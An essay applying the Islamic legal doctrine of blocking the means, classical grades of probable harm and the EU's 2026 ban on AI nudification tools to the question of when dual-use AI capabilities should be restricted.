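# When should an AI capability be restricted because of what it probably enables?

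## The question and the legal doctrine of blocking the means

Many things that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do are harmless or useful in themselves but also make it easier for somebody to do serious harm. A system that finds security flaws in software can help engineers repair them and thieves exploit them. A system that can plan how to make a drug may also be able to plan how to make a poison. The company that builds such a system need not be doing anything wrong, and neither are most of its users, but some users probably will misuse it. Companies and governments therefore have to decide, before anyone is harmed, whether this probable misuse is reason enough to restrict the capability, what must be proved, and who must prove it.

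The choice of who bears the burden of proof often settles whether a capability is restricted. If the person who wants a restriction must prove that harm will follow, the proof tends to come only when the harm happens. If the developer must prove that no harm will follow, almost nothing is allowed, since nobody can show that a tool will never be misused. Two well-known modern approaches are the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious threat, and export controls on goods with both civil and military uses. A much older approach, less familiar outside the Muslim world, is the Islamic legal doctrine of blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i'*), under which an act that is permissible in itself may become forbidden because it leads to something forbidden. Muslim jurists have argued for more than a thousand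 years about how probable, frequent and intended the harm has to be.

### Capabilities, dual use and restrictions

A capability is something that people can get an AI system to do if they try. So a system that refuses a dangerous request but complies once the user rewords it has the capability. Dual-use means having both legitimate and harmful uses, though in export law the term has a narrower meaning and refers to goods with both civil and military uses. The danger can also come from civilian projects. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) maps these risks and presents responsible innovation as a first step towards reducing them.

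A restriction is any measure that limits a capability or access to it. Roughly from the lightest to the heaviest:

- A developer can train the system to refuse certain requests and leave the rest of it open to everyone.
- Monitoring leaves the capability in place, while the developer watches how people use it and cuts off those who abuse it.
- Under vetted access, only people who have shown who they are and why they need the capability can use it.
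- A staged release gives the capability to a small group first, such as the people who must defend against its misuse, and to the public later.
- Withholding the weights means offering the system as a service while keeping back the learned numbers with which anyone could run a copy and strip out its safeguards.
- Developers can try to keep the capability from arising at all, for instance by leaving the relevant material out of the training data.
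- A ban forbids anyone to build a system that has the capability.

### Permissibility as the starting point

Jurists derive Islamic law chiefly from the Qur'an and from the Sunnah, the recorded sayings and practice of the Prophet Muhammad. They sort human acts into five classes: obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked and forbidden. An act the law does not address is permissible by default. In his textbook *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, Kamali traces this default to verses that place the earth and its resources at the service of human beings. He likens it to the modern principle of legality, under which people may do whatever the law does not prohibit. The default has exceptions, such as relations between the sexes, which are prohibited by default. Some of the Mu'tazila, an early theological school, rejected it and held that everything is forbidden until something indicates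 that it is allowed.

The default comes with a rule of evidence that doubt does not displace certainty. For example, someone who has washed for prayer remains ritually pure until something ends that state, and merely suspecting that something has ended it is not enough. Applied to AI, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, at least initially.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also makes permission the default. The academy, a council of jurists attached to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (*fiqh* means jurisprudence), ruled that developing and using AI is permissible on six conditions. Most are unsurprising, such as a lawful purpose, honesty and protection for people's information and rights. The condition that AI must not involve threats to individual, societal or national security is harder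 to apply. Nearly every dual-use capability almost always poses some threat, so a strict reading cancels the default for nearly all of them. A looser reading needs a standard for how much threat is too much, which the resolution doesn't provide. Thirty years earlier, the academy had adopted something close to such a standard in a resolution on blocking the means.

### The parts of the doctrine

*Dhari'a* (plural *dhara'i'*) is a means to an end, and *sadd* means blocking. Kamali explains that jurists turn to the doctrine when the means and the end differ in value, typically when a lawful act is likely to bring about an unlawful result. Where both are bad, the ordinary prohibitions already apply. *The Tenth Source*, an English account of this principle in the method of the jurist Malik ibn Anas, therefore leaves out wine and theft, which are harms in themselves. A program written purely to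 extort money would also fall outside the doctrine, because it can be condemned without considering its probable consequences.

Shamsuddin (2024), in *Statistical Evaluation of Conduciveness in Sadd al-Dharāʾiʿ*, reports that the modern scholar al-Burhani divided the doctrine into three parts: a means, a forbidden end, and conduciveness, which is the degree to which the means leads to the end. The means must be within the person's own power, permissible to begin with and of some benefit. For conduciveness, al-Burhani requires a strong suspicion that the end will follow. In the AI case, the means is building, releasing or using a capability, and the end is a crime such as a break-in or a poisoning. Disagreements are usually about conduciveness, since people seldom dispute that such crimes are wrong.

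A means need not be the only way to reach its end. Kamali distinguishes it from a preliminary, which the end requires, as prayer requires washing. The doctrine can therefore cover a capability even if, as people often object, criminals could get the same help elsewhere. Whether they could does affect how much good a restriction would do.

The doctrine has a converse, opening the means (*fath al-dhara'i'*), which holds that an act leading to a required or valuable end should itself be required or allowed. *The Tenth Source* quotes the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi, who held that opening the means is as much a duty as blocking them. Jurists used the converse to allow ransom payments for captives. Giving money to an enemy is normally unlawful because it strengthens him, but leaving the captives in his hands is worse. An AI capability can fall under both halves of the doctrine when defenders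 need it as much as attackers do.

### The verse on insulting idols

The model case is a verse of the Qur'an (6:108) that tells Muslims not to insult the gods of idol worshippers, because the worshippers might insult God in return. Denouncing idols is otherwise permissible for a Muslim, and even praiseworthy. Kamali stresses that the prohibition rests on the expected result, so it holds even if nobody responds by insulting God. The speaker's motive doesn't matter either. According to *The Tenth Source*, God takes sincere intentions into account in the next world, but rulings in this world depend on the results of an act, because this world rests on people's welfare and on justice.

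This verse fits the AI question better than many of the textbook examples. The rule against an unrelated man and woman being alone together, for example, restrains the people who might themselves sin. In the verse, the wrong is committed by third parties, adults who make up their own minds, yet the believer must still hold back. In much everyday moral thinking, by contrast, a person who freely chooses to do wrong bears the blame, and whoever supplied the occasion does not. The doctrine is compatible with blaming the wrongdoer, but jurists applying it treat his choice as foreseeable and consider how likely it is.

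Other early precedents involve different paths to harm. The Prophet suspended the penalty for theft during battles, for fear that offenders would defect to the enemy. The caliph Umar told an official named Hudhayfah to divorce his Jewish wife. When Hudhayfah asked whether the marriage was unlawful, Umar said it was not, but he feared that other men would follow the example. A careful description of one act's direct effects would miss this kind of harm, because it comes from imitation. Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century jurist, recorded at least seventy-seven rulings of this kind by the Prophet's companions and later scholars.

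### Where the schools stand

Of the four main Sunni schools of law, the Malikis and Hanbalis count blocking the means as a source of law in its own right. The Hanafis and Shafi'is do not, because they hold that a jurist can reach the necessary rulings by other methods, above all by analogy from settled cases.

Accounts vary on how far the Shafi'is differ in practice. Carr, in *Does the Shafi’i school use Sadd al-Dharia’ as a source of law?*, says that the school does not use the doctrine. The Malay study *Pemikiran Imam Al-Syafi'i mengenai Sadd Al-Dhara`i' sebagai Sumber Hukum* finds that al-Shafi'i is said to have left it off his list of sources but applied it indirectly in many of his opinions. Both can be right, since Carr's claim is about the school's official sources and the study's is about its founder's rulings. Al-Qarafi, a Maliki, acknowledged that other schools also block means,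 though he wrote that his own blocks more of them.

Only the Zahiris, a smaller school, reject the doctrine altogether. Their leading thinker, Ibn Hazm, held that people must obey God's law literally and without additions, according to the encyclopaedia article *Ibn Hazm*. On this view, revelation is complete, so whatever it doesn't mention is allowed, and a jurist who forbids an act because of what it might lead to is adding a prohibition of his own. A similar secular objection is that only a legislature may create offences, and that a regulator who restricts lawful tools because of a forecast is making law without authority.

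For decisions about AI, the relevant disagreement about blocking the means is over how much evidence is needed, which is the subject of the academy's ruling. It matters little whether the doctrine counts as a source of law or as a habit of reasoning.

### Resolution 92

*Sad Dharai (Blocking Means to Evil)* (1995), Resolution 92 of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, calls the doctrine a fundamental principle of Islamic law and defines it as prohibiting something otherwise permissible that people may use to commit wrongs. The English text sometimes translates *dhari'a* ("means") as "evasive legal device". This is misleading, because the same text explains that a means, unlike a trick, does not depend on deliberate intention.

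The academy sorted means into three classes, much as al-Qarafi had done seven centuries earlier. Jurists agree that means should be prohibited if the Qur'an or the Sunnah names them, or if they definitely or most probably lead to evil, as with al-Qarafi's example of digging wells in public paths. They agree that means should be left open if their benefit exceeds their harm, as with growing grapes, which can be made into wine. They disagree about acts that seem sound but that people often use to achieve something prohibited. The standard example is a pair of sales in which A sells a garment to B for ten coins payable in six months and immediately buys it back for eight in cash. A has the garment again, and B has in effect borrowed eight coins at an interest of two, which Islamic law forbids.

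The resolution then gives two general norms. A means is permissible if it rarely leads to evil, or if its benefits are more likely than its harm. It is prohibited if it definitely or usually leads to evil, or if the likely harm is greater than the benefit.

These norms are usable but leave two gaps. First, each norm applies a test of frequency or a comparison of benefit and harm, with no rule for which takes priority. If a capability very rarely leads to disaster, but the disaster would be enormous, the rarity of the disaster favours permission while the comparison may well favour prohibition. In Shamsuddin's account, al-Burhani suggests resolving this by letting the danger of the result, as well as the number of cases, strengthen conduciveness. Second, harm that is frequent but does not occur in most cases meets neither the "rarely" test nor the "in most cases" test, and the schools disagree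 about it.

### What a secular decision can borrow

The debate about wells and credit sales is useful here because it grades evidence. Jurists ask how strong the link must be between an act with real benefits and a harm that someone may commit through it before the presumption of freedom is overridden. The reasoning needs no religious premise. Ibn al-Qayyim himself appealed to worldly practice in a passage that *The Tenth Source* quotes. He argued that a king who forbids his army something and then permits everything that leads to it contradicts himself, and that a doctor who wants to end an illness forbids the patient whatever brings it on. The comparison shows that blocking means is ordinary prudence, but it doesn't show which means to block, since no sensible king or doctor blocks them all.

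Jurists recognize the danger of blocking too much. Kamali gives the example of an upright man who refuses to manage an orphan's property for fear of misusing it, and so leaves the orphan worse off. Shamsuddin cites a 2012 warning from Egypt's official fatwa body that overusing the doctrine leads people to give up permissible and even obligatory acts. He also lists a ruling by a Malaysian mufti, a jurist who gives legal opinions, against the photo-editing app FaceApp and the video platform TikTok, partly on the ground that TikTok could diminish Islamic morals. That harm is so loosely defined that almost any popular technology would count as a means to it.

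*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) applies the doctrine to AI and has a related weakness. It would bar AI systems from issuing religious rulings on their own, in part because people might stop seeking guidance from living scholars. It accepts blocking the means even where the later harm is neither immediate nor certain. The doctrine does not usually require certainty, but al-Burhani's standard of strong suspicion requires more than a plausible story. The paper cites earlier disruptions of scholarly authority, from the printing press to the internet, but does not estimate how probable or how large the new one would be.

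The same paper includes elements that a secular authority cannot adopt. It counts consequences in the hereafter among the benefits and harms, and it ranks the preservation of religion as the highest objective of the law. A secular authority also has to take its list of forbidden ends from criminal law, treaties or some other public agreement about what counts as serious harm, rather than from scripture. Losing religious authority matters most for the disputed question of frequent harm. *The Tenth Source* gives three reasons for Malik's stricter view. One is that the Prophet prohibited several acts, such as building mosques over graves, whose feared result was neither certain nor probable. To anyone who isn't a believer, these precedents are examples of caution without authority, so the case for caution has to rest on the other two reasons, that repeated harm is real harm and that preventing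 harm comes before securing benefits.

Scale creates a further difficulty. A farmer who sells grapes to a winemaker knows his one buyer's trade, but a company that releases an AI system makes a single decision about perhaps millions of users, nearly all of them harmless. If the test is whether the means leads to harm in most cases, giving any one user access passes, but the release as a whole may fail because someone will almost certainly use the system to do harm.

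## Describing the capability, the harm and the path between them

Anyone estimating how often a capability leads to harm must first define the capability. A company that releases an AI image editor could accurately describe it as a tool for editing images, for altering photographs of real people, or for undressing people in photographs. Harm is rare among image edits in general and very common among edits that undress people, so the choice of description largely determines whether the capability is restricted.

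The jurists' own examples depend on this kind of detail. According to *The Tenth Source*, Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century Maliki, held that digging a well next to the door of a dark house definitely leads to harm, while digging one where people would not normally fall in rarely does. We can't usefully say how dangerous it is to dig a well without knowing its location.

### Ibn al-Qayyim's four classes

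Ibn al-Qayyim, who collected the early precedents for the doctrine, also sorted the words and deeds that lead to evil. *The Tenth Source* sets out his four classes:

- Some acts are forbidden and bound to cause harm. His examples are wine, because it makes people drunk, slander, because it spreads lies, and fornication, because it can leave a child's paternity in doubt.
- Some acts are permissible, but a person uses them with a harmful intent. A man may make a sale only to disguise interest on a loan. He may also marry a divorced woman only so that her former husband can take her back, since after a final divorce the couple may not remarry until she has been married to someone else.
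- Some permissible acts usually do more harm than good, even if nobody intends the harm. Insulting idols in front of their worshippers belongs here.
- Some permissible acts may lead to evil but usually do more good than harm. Al-Qarafi's example of growing grapes fits this class.

*The Tenth Source* accepts these divisions as logic but objects that the doctrine covers only means, and that acts bound to cause harm, such as drinking wine, are ends. Ibn al-Qayyim could answer that drinking is a separate event from the drunkenness it leads to.

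The objection matters in practice because it changes what has to be proved. If an act is only a means to a wrong, someone has to estimate how often it leads to one, which is unnecessary if the act is itself wrong. People who want to ban a tool therefore have a motive to describe it as wrong in itself, because then they don't have to find that evidence.

### Tools made to undress people, and tools that can

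A "nudification" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic picture of the same person naked. Unless that person has agreed, the app's ordinary use is itself the harm. This is about as close as software comes to Ibn al-Qayyim's class of acts that are bound to cause harm. Strictly, making the picture is the evil in itself and selling the app is a means to it, because a customer still has to choose a photograph and upload it. But the link between the two is so strong that the ruling is the same as if selling the app were an evil in itself.

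People use general image generators for illustrations, advertisements and family photographs, and if only a small share of users misuse such a generator, it probably does more good than harm. Someone who uses it to make a fake nude image of a classmate is a case of harmful intent, and the simplest response would be to punish that person and leave the generator unrestricted.

A general tool with weak safeguards can do the same damage as a specialized app, and it may reach far more people. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that European lawmakers agreed on a ban after global outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Grok, Elon Musk's general-purpose chatbot. A ban that covered only specialized apps would have missed the product that caused the outrage.

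### The EU ban

The ban is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence. The regulation makes exceptions for police work and for tests of whether a system complies.

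A company that puts a system on the market breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works, people can obtain it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

The rule for deployers, the Act's term for those who use a system professionally, is narrower. They break it only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A deployer who makes such material by accident does not break the rule, nor does one who makes lawful pictures with a poorly safeguarded generator.

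The regulation also limits the forbidden material, leaving out cartoons, physically impossible bodies and people nobody could identify. It allows changing the background of an existing intimate picture, but not making the picture more explicit. Virtual fitting rooms and medical images remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts or if the person consents, and doctors may proceed without consent when a patient is unable to give it. A believable body in an absurd setting is still banned, because the test of realism applies only to the person.

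The preamble adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. The ban therefore applies to selling a product that reliably undresses people and lacks adequate protection against this, not to image generation itself. Because the safeguards are part of the description, legislators did not have to decide whether image generators do more good than harm, or what share of users must misuse one before it becomes unlawful. A company with a general tool can comply by adding protection, such as removing material from the training data, training the system to refuse, filtering requests and results, or detecting abuse.

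Under this approach, the difficulty is deciding what counts as "adequate". The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the preamble also accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood. In EU law a preamble helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a company that relies on the preamble's more lenient wording takes a risk. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology news site.

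The law bans making nude pictures of people without their consent. Its preamble appears to let even an app designed for nude pictures operate if it can reliably collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Politicians have described the ban more simply. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps".

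The maximum fine for violating the ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). But nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. These sites are also the easiest cases to classify, so a clearer definition would not have taken them offline.

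### Al-Ahidab's ruling on deepfakes

*Blocking Excuses in Dealing with Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Al-Ahidab, 2026) applies the Islamic doctrine directly to AI ("blocking excuses" is the journal's translation of the doctrine's name). Al-Ahidab, who teaches legal theory at Majmaah University in Saudi Arabia, links each technology to one of five things that Islamic law protects: religion, life, reason, honour and wealth. She places deepfakes under honour. She defines them as fake AI-generated pictures or sound that are hard to tell from real ones, and writes that most deepfakes are pornographic and that women are their main victims. She also lists false news, extortion and a general loss of trust in recordings.

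Her ruling begins with the usual presumption that a technique is permissible. She then forbids specific uses of deepfakes, namely lying, forgery, defamation, extortion and attacks on people's honour. But when she turns to blocking the means, she concludes that barring use of the technique is safer, despite its benefits, because people might otherwise come to take violations of honour lightly and develop the technique further. She would allow it under fixed conditions in certain cases, such as medical training. This reverses the initial presumption, since the technique is now blocked by default and each good use needs an exception.

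Al-Ahidab's exceptions show that the description is too broad. They include virtual-reality simulations for practising consultations, 3D-printed models of spinal injuries and tumours, and virtual videos that protect patients' privacy. Only the videos come close to being deepfakes. A 3D-printed tumour is not one under her own definition, and a simulated consultation need not be one either, so neither should need an exception.

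She proposes two narrower rules elsewhere in the same study. In her conclusions, she bars deepfakes used for an abusive purpose. In her list of safeguards, she would bar any application that violates people's dignity, for instance by altering their pictures or voices without permission. A ban on the technique would stop a museum from recreating the voice of an elderly veteran who has agreed to it, unless the museum obtained an exception, while both narrower rules would allow it. A comedian who imitates a politician's voice without permission might comply with the first narrower rule but break the second.

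When she discusses other technologies, Al-Ahidab focuses more consistently on how they are used. She calls recommendation systems neutral, allowing honest recommendations but forbidding false "best-seller" labels and invented reviews. Some scholars would ban cryptocurrencies because criminals launder money with them. She replies that the judgement should fall on whoever misuses them, but she would still block cryptocurrencies if they often led to something forbidden.

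She could defend the stricter treatment of deepfakes by pointing out that most of them are pornographic, which would place the technique among things that usually do more harm than good. But she gives no figure, and the share depends on what counts as a deepfake. It would be lower if film effects and dubbed speech were included. The definition also matters for her proposal that joint committees of religious and technical experts review new applications before release, because a committee would have to choose among her three descriptions before it could start.

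### How narrowly to describe the act

Some invented figures show how much the description matters. Suppose people make a million edits a day with an image editor. Of these, 200,000 alter photographs of real people, and 2,000 undress someone. In 1,900 of those 2,000, the person has not consented, and all the other edits are harmless.

| Description of the act | Edits a day | Harmful edits | Rate of harm |
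|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing | 1,000,000 | 1,900 | 0.19% |
| Editing photographs of real people | 200,000 | 1,900 | 0.95% |
| Undressing people in photographs | 2,000 | 1,900 | 95% |

The victims are the same in every row. Under Resolution 92, a jurist who looks only at frequency could permit image editing because it rarely leads to evil and prohibit undressing people in images because it usually does. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many groups, each with its own rate, and the rates don't show which group to use.

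The description of the capability should match what the restriction would take away. Shutting down the whole editor would prevent 998,100 harmless edits a day, so anyone who proposes it has to justify it using the rate of harm across all image editing. Refusing requests to undress people would prevent 100 harmless edits a day, so the 95% rate is the relevant one. If the filter also blocks swimwear catalogues and medical pictures, the count of harmless edits should include those too.

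The developer must also be able to separate the narrow act from the rest. A company that runs the editor on its own servers can refuse certain requests. If it publishes the weights, other people can remove the refusals and the company can no longer block only the undressing, so it has to decide whether to release the whole model, with all its uses. The European Union recognizes part of this difference in the preamble to its regulation, where it counts open-source release as a factor in which corrective measures are reasonable.

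A description can also be too narrow. "Undressing people without their consent" has a 100% rate of harm only because the description includes the harm, so no evidence about users could change that figure. The phrase defines the offence well but is a poor description of the means, for the same reason that *The Tenth Source* left wine and theft out of the doctrine.

### A template for the description

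Al-Burhani's division into a means, a forbidden end and the conduciveness between them, as Shamsuddin reports it, is a good start. A product with many users needs a more detailed description, with six parts:

- The actor is whoever has to make the decision, such as a company that runs an image editor on its own servers.
- The capability is what people can get the system to do, here turning a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude.
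- The user is anyone who can reach the capability. This may be everybody with an account or only a few vetted medical illustrators.
- The act is what the user does with the capability, such as uploading a classmate's photograph and asking the editor to remove the clothes.
- The harm is the forbidden result, in terms that allow someone to check whether it has happened. Here it is a realistic nude picture of an identifiable person who did not consent.
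- The free choices are all the points between the actor's decision and the harm at which somebody could do otherwise. The company chooses whether to release the editor and with what safeguards. The user chooses the photograph, makes the request and, if the editor refuses, decides whether to try to get round the refusal.

The choices that lead to harm depend on how the harm is defined. If the harm is making the picture, as in the EU regulation, it has occurred once the editor returns the picture. If the harm is public humiliation, the user must also decide to share the picture, so fewer requests will end in harm.

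Some capabilities lead to harm only after people make several further choices. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the user still has to obtain the ingredients, make the poison and give it to someone. Each choice makes the harm less certain and is also a point where a restriction could work. The intentions of the people making these choices are a separate matter, as is marginal risk, which is the harm the capability adds to what would happen without it.

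## How probable the harm must be

After describing a capability, the harm and the choices in between, a company or regulator must still judge how likely the harm is. Muslim jurists often use a four-grade scale that dates from fourteenth-century Granada. In *The Reconciliation of the Fundamentals of Islamic Law*, al-Shatibi sorted lawful acts by whether the harm they lead to is certain, probable, frequent or rare, and discussed the ruling for each grade. Scholars barely noticed the book for several centuries, according to *Al-Muwāfaqāt fī Uṣūl al-Sharīʽa, volume I*, an English translation and study of its first part. Legal reformers took it up in the last century, and modern accounts of blocking the means repeat the four grades, often with different examples.

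### Which acts the grades cover

The four grades are the last four of the eight types of act that al-Shatibi lists. They cover a person who wants something lawful, does not mean to hurt anyone, and could give the act up without being injured himself. If giving it up would injure him, his own interest generally comes first, even when somebody else suffers. One jurist he quotes said that if a ruler unjustly taxes a whole district, a man who can escape the tax may do so, although his neighbours will then have to pay his share. On this reasoning, a hospital that needs an AI system to find security holes in its own network has a stronger claim to it than a company that merely wants to add a feature.

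Al-Shatibi deals separately with harm to the public. In such cases, the public interest outweighs a private one unless the private person would suffer an irreparable loss. For instance, the Prophet's companions took land to enlarge his mosque, although some of the owners did not agree. Strictly, the four grades therefore concern harm to particular people. But al-Shatibi does not always keep to this limit, since one of his examples is selling arms to the enemy. Later writers apply the grades to harm of every kind.

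### The four grades

Harm is certain when it follows in the ordinary course of events. Al-Shatibi's example is a well dug behind the door of a dark house, which he forbids even if the digger only wants water. He reasons that someone who knows his act will injure people and goes ahead anyway has either failed to consider how else he could do it or wants the injury, and that neither is acceptable. The digger must pay for the damage, though al-Shatibi does not treat him as having intended it.

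Forbidding an act and making someone pay for its results are separate decisions. Jasser Auda, in *Maqasid as Philosophy of Islamic Law*, reports that jurists agree on forbidding people to dig a well in a public road but disagree about whether the digger is liable for injuries. They also disagree about a man who digs on his own land so close to his neighbour's wall that the wall collapses. Some hold that lawful use of one's own property cannot create liability, and others make him pay. A legislature can likewise leave an AI capability legal and make its developer pay for the damage.

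Acts that rarely cause harm remain permissible, and the person who does them is not at fault even if they know an accident could happen. Al-Shatibi's examples include the well that people are unlikely to fall into and food that usually harms nobody. Okenwa's *The Principle of Sadd adh-Dharī‘ah (Blocking the Means) and Its Application* adds the example of men and women living in the same village, which occasionally leads to adultery.

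Harm is probable when an act usually, but not always, causes it. Al-Shatibi's examples include selling arms to the enemy and selling grapes to a winemaker. *The Tenth Source* replaces the first example with selling weapons during a civil war, which is a weaker case. An enemy army will almost certainly use the weapons against the seller's own side, but some buyers in a civil war may only want to defend their homes.

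Al-Shatibi calls probable harm "a ground for disagreement" and prefers to treat it like certain harm, but he judges the person more leniently. A merchant who sells grapes to a winemaker wants the money, and the likelihood of drunkenness does not prove that he intended it. He is at most negligent, and less so than the man who dug the well behind the door. Al-Shatibi still considers the sale wrong, because the merchant is helping someone else to sin.

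Harm is frequent but not predominant when it happens often, but not in most cases. The standard example is a pair of credit sales that can disguise a loan at interest. The schools disagree about this grade of harm. Al-Shafi'i and Abu Hanifa allow such sales because sale is lawful in principle, while Malik forbids them because the harm recurs so often.

### Why probability is enough

Jurists call the standard for the third case, the grapes and the weapons, prevailing probability (*ghalabat al-zann*). It means a well-founded judgement that something is more likely than not. Al-Shatibi gives three reasons for giving it the same weight as knowledge.

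One reason to act on probable harm is that the law already acts on probability in practical matters. A judge who hears credible witnesses to a killing thinks it likely, but does not know, that they are telling the truth. He has to give judgment anyway, because a court that insisted on certainty could hardly convict anyone. A merchant who sells grapes to a customer he knows makes wine for a living has about as good evidence that the grapes will become wine.

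Another reason is scriptural precedent. Al-Shatibi counts the verse against insulting idols as a case of probable harm. He reports that before the verse came, the idol worshippers had warned that they would insult God unless Muslims stopped insulting their gods, so the prediction rested on an explicit threat. He also notes that the Prophet spared hypocrites because executing them would have led unbelievers to say that Muhammad killed his own companions.

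The remaining reason is the general prohibition on helping others to do wrong.

A secular authority can use the comparison with courts, but it is imperfect because witnesses describe past events and a judge can question them, while a forecast about an AI system concerns what strangers will choose to do. The grape merchant knows his buyer's habits, and the idol worshippers had announced what they would do, so those cases mostly avoid this difficulty. An AI company that knows only a new user's email address has no comparable evidence about that user, though it may have good evidence about users in general.

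### Why rare harm does not count

Al-Shatibi ignores rare harm because almost no benefit comes without some harm. If a slight chance of injury were enough to forbid an act, people could not dig wells, sell food or hold trials. Courts are one of his main examples. Islamic law lets judges decide cases of homicide, property and sexual offences on testimony, even though witnesses sometimes lie and judges sometimes make mistakes.

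He also uses the rule that travellers may shorten their prayers, which exists because travel is hard. A king who travels in comfort may still shorten his prayers, while a labourer who does exhausting work at home may not. The law is based on the usual case, even though it fits some people badly.

A false conviction may be unlikely in any one trial, but over many thousands of trials, courts will almost certainly convict some innocent person. Al-Shatibi still classes this harm as rare, so he must be looking at the share of cases that go wrong, not at whether any case ever does.

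The two ways of counting give very different results for a widely used AI system. If each user has a probability *p* of committing a crime with it, and *n* users act independently, the chance of at least one crime is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a million people use the system and one in 100,000 would commit fraud with it. The company should expect about ten frauds, and the chance of at least one is more than 99.99%, but the harm is still rare on al-Shatibi's way of counting.

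That seems right for fraud. If ten users in a million commit fraud, that calls for police and better safeguards, but it is hardly a reason to take the system away from everyone else. It seems wrong if each of the ten would try to start an epidemic. Al-Shatibi's examples of rare harm are mostly accidents and mistakes that injure a few people at a time, so a low rate also keeps the total damage low. When a single success could kill thousands, the share of harmless users is a poor measure of the danger, and the company has to estimate how many attempts there will be and how likely they are to succeed.

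### Al-Qarafi's three classes

Al-Qarafi divides means into those that jurists agree to block, those they agree to leave open, and those they disagree about, and Resolution 92 resembles this division. In the list that *The Tenth Source* quotes, the means that everyone blocks include digging wells in public roads, putting poison in people's food, and insulting idols in front of those who worship them. Carr gives the same classes from a Shafi'i point of view and adds people living under one roof, despite the risk of fornication, to the means that everyone leaves open.

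The two classifications mostly match, but not in the case of probable harm:

| Grade of harm in al-Shatibi | Typical example | Al-Qarafi's class | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | A well behind a door in the dark | Agreed to be blocked | Yes |
| Probable | Grapes sold to a winemaker; insulting idols | Insulting idols is agreed to be blocked; his list omits the sale to the winemaker | Only in part, because al-Shatibi says that jurists disagree about this grade |
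| Frequent but not predominant | Credit sales | Disputed | Yes |
| Rare | A well where nobody is likely to fall in | Agreed to be left open | Yes |

The two classifications don't match because al-Qarafi sorts acts by jurists' opinions of them, while al-Shatibi sorts them by how likely they are to lead to harm. Al-Qarafi can put two equally risky acts in different classes if scripture mentions only one of them. Someone deciding about a new technology needs al-Shatibi's kind of classification, since there is no settled opinion to look up.

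### Do jurists agree about weapons and grapes?

Okenwa writes that al-Shatibi reported a consensus against selling weapons in wartime and grapes to a winemaker. Okenwa also cites Abu Zahra, a twentieth-century Egyptian scholar, who found that only the Malikis and Hanbalis forbid these sales. The modern scholar Badran agrees with Abu Zahra, as does Auda, who says the other schools allow the sales because they require the harm to be certain.

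The claim of consensus seems to conflict with al-Shatibi's discussion of the grade, where he says that jurists disagree. He may have meant that they disagree about probable harm in general but agree about these particular sales. *The Tenth Source* goes further and says that nearly all scholars treat a means like its end when it definitely or probably leads to that end, even if they do not call this blocking the means.

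Part of the dispute may be about what it means to forbid a sale. A jurist can hold that a merchant sins by selling grapes to a winemaker, but that the contract is valid and the merchant may keep the money. Someone counting opinions about sin will therefore find more agreement than someone counting opinions about contracts. Similarly, in modern law, a government can punish a company for knowingly serving a criminal without making the company's product unlawful.

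The answer affects how far Resolution 92 can be relied on, since it reports agreement on blocking both certain and most probable harm. If Abu Zahra is right, the agreement covers only certain harm, and prevailing probability is the standard of two of the four schools. That standard is still reasonable for a secular authority, but the authority would have to argue for it and could not present it as the common view of Muslim jurists.

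### Ibn Hazm's objection

Ibn Hazm (994–1064), a Zahiri jurist in Muslim Spain, would not accept prevailing probability at all. According to the reference site islam.wiki, he argues in his *Ihkam*, a long work on legal theory, that analogy brings human conjecture into divine law. The same objection applies to blocking the means. A jurist who forbids a sale of grapes because the buyer will probably make wine is basing a prohibition on a guess about the future. The Shia also reject the doctrine, according to Auda.

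Ibn Hazm did accept some caution. If someone knows for certain that one of two things in front of him is forbidden but cannot tell which, he must leave both alone until he can. If he only suspects that one of them is forbidden, he has no such duty.

Ibn Hazm's case would be a weak argument against an AI system with a million users, even though it is practically certain that some of them are criminals and nobody knows which. In his case the forbidden thing is already there, and taking it would itself be the wrong. A user who might commit fraud next month has not yet done anything, and giving him an account is not fraud.

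The best reply to Ibn Hazm is that judges punish people on the word of witnesses who could be lying, and if probability can justify a punishment, it is hard to see why it can't justify a prohibition. A follower of Ibn Hazm can answer that judges who accept witnesses are obeying scripture, whereas merchants have no scriptural command to predict what their customers will do. This is a good answer within his theology, where everything depends on what God has authorized.

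Ibn Hazm's objection is much less effective against a modern state, where a legislature can authorize a regulator to act on forecasts, just as scripture authorized judges to act on testimony. The objection then becomes a demand that someone with the authority to do so set the standard of proof in advance. That demand is reasonable, and an AI company that restricts its own product on a vague feeling of danger does not meet it.

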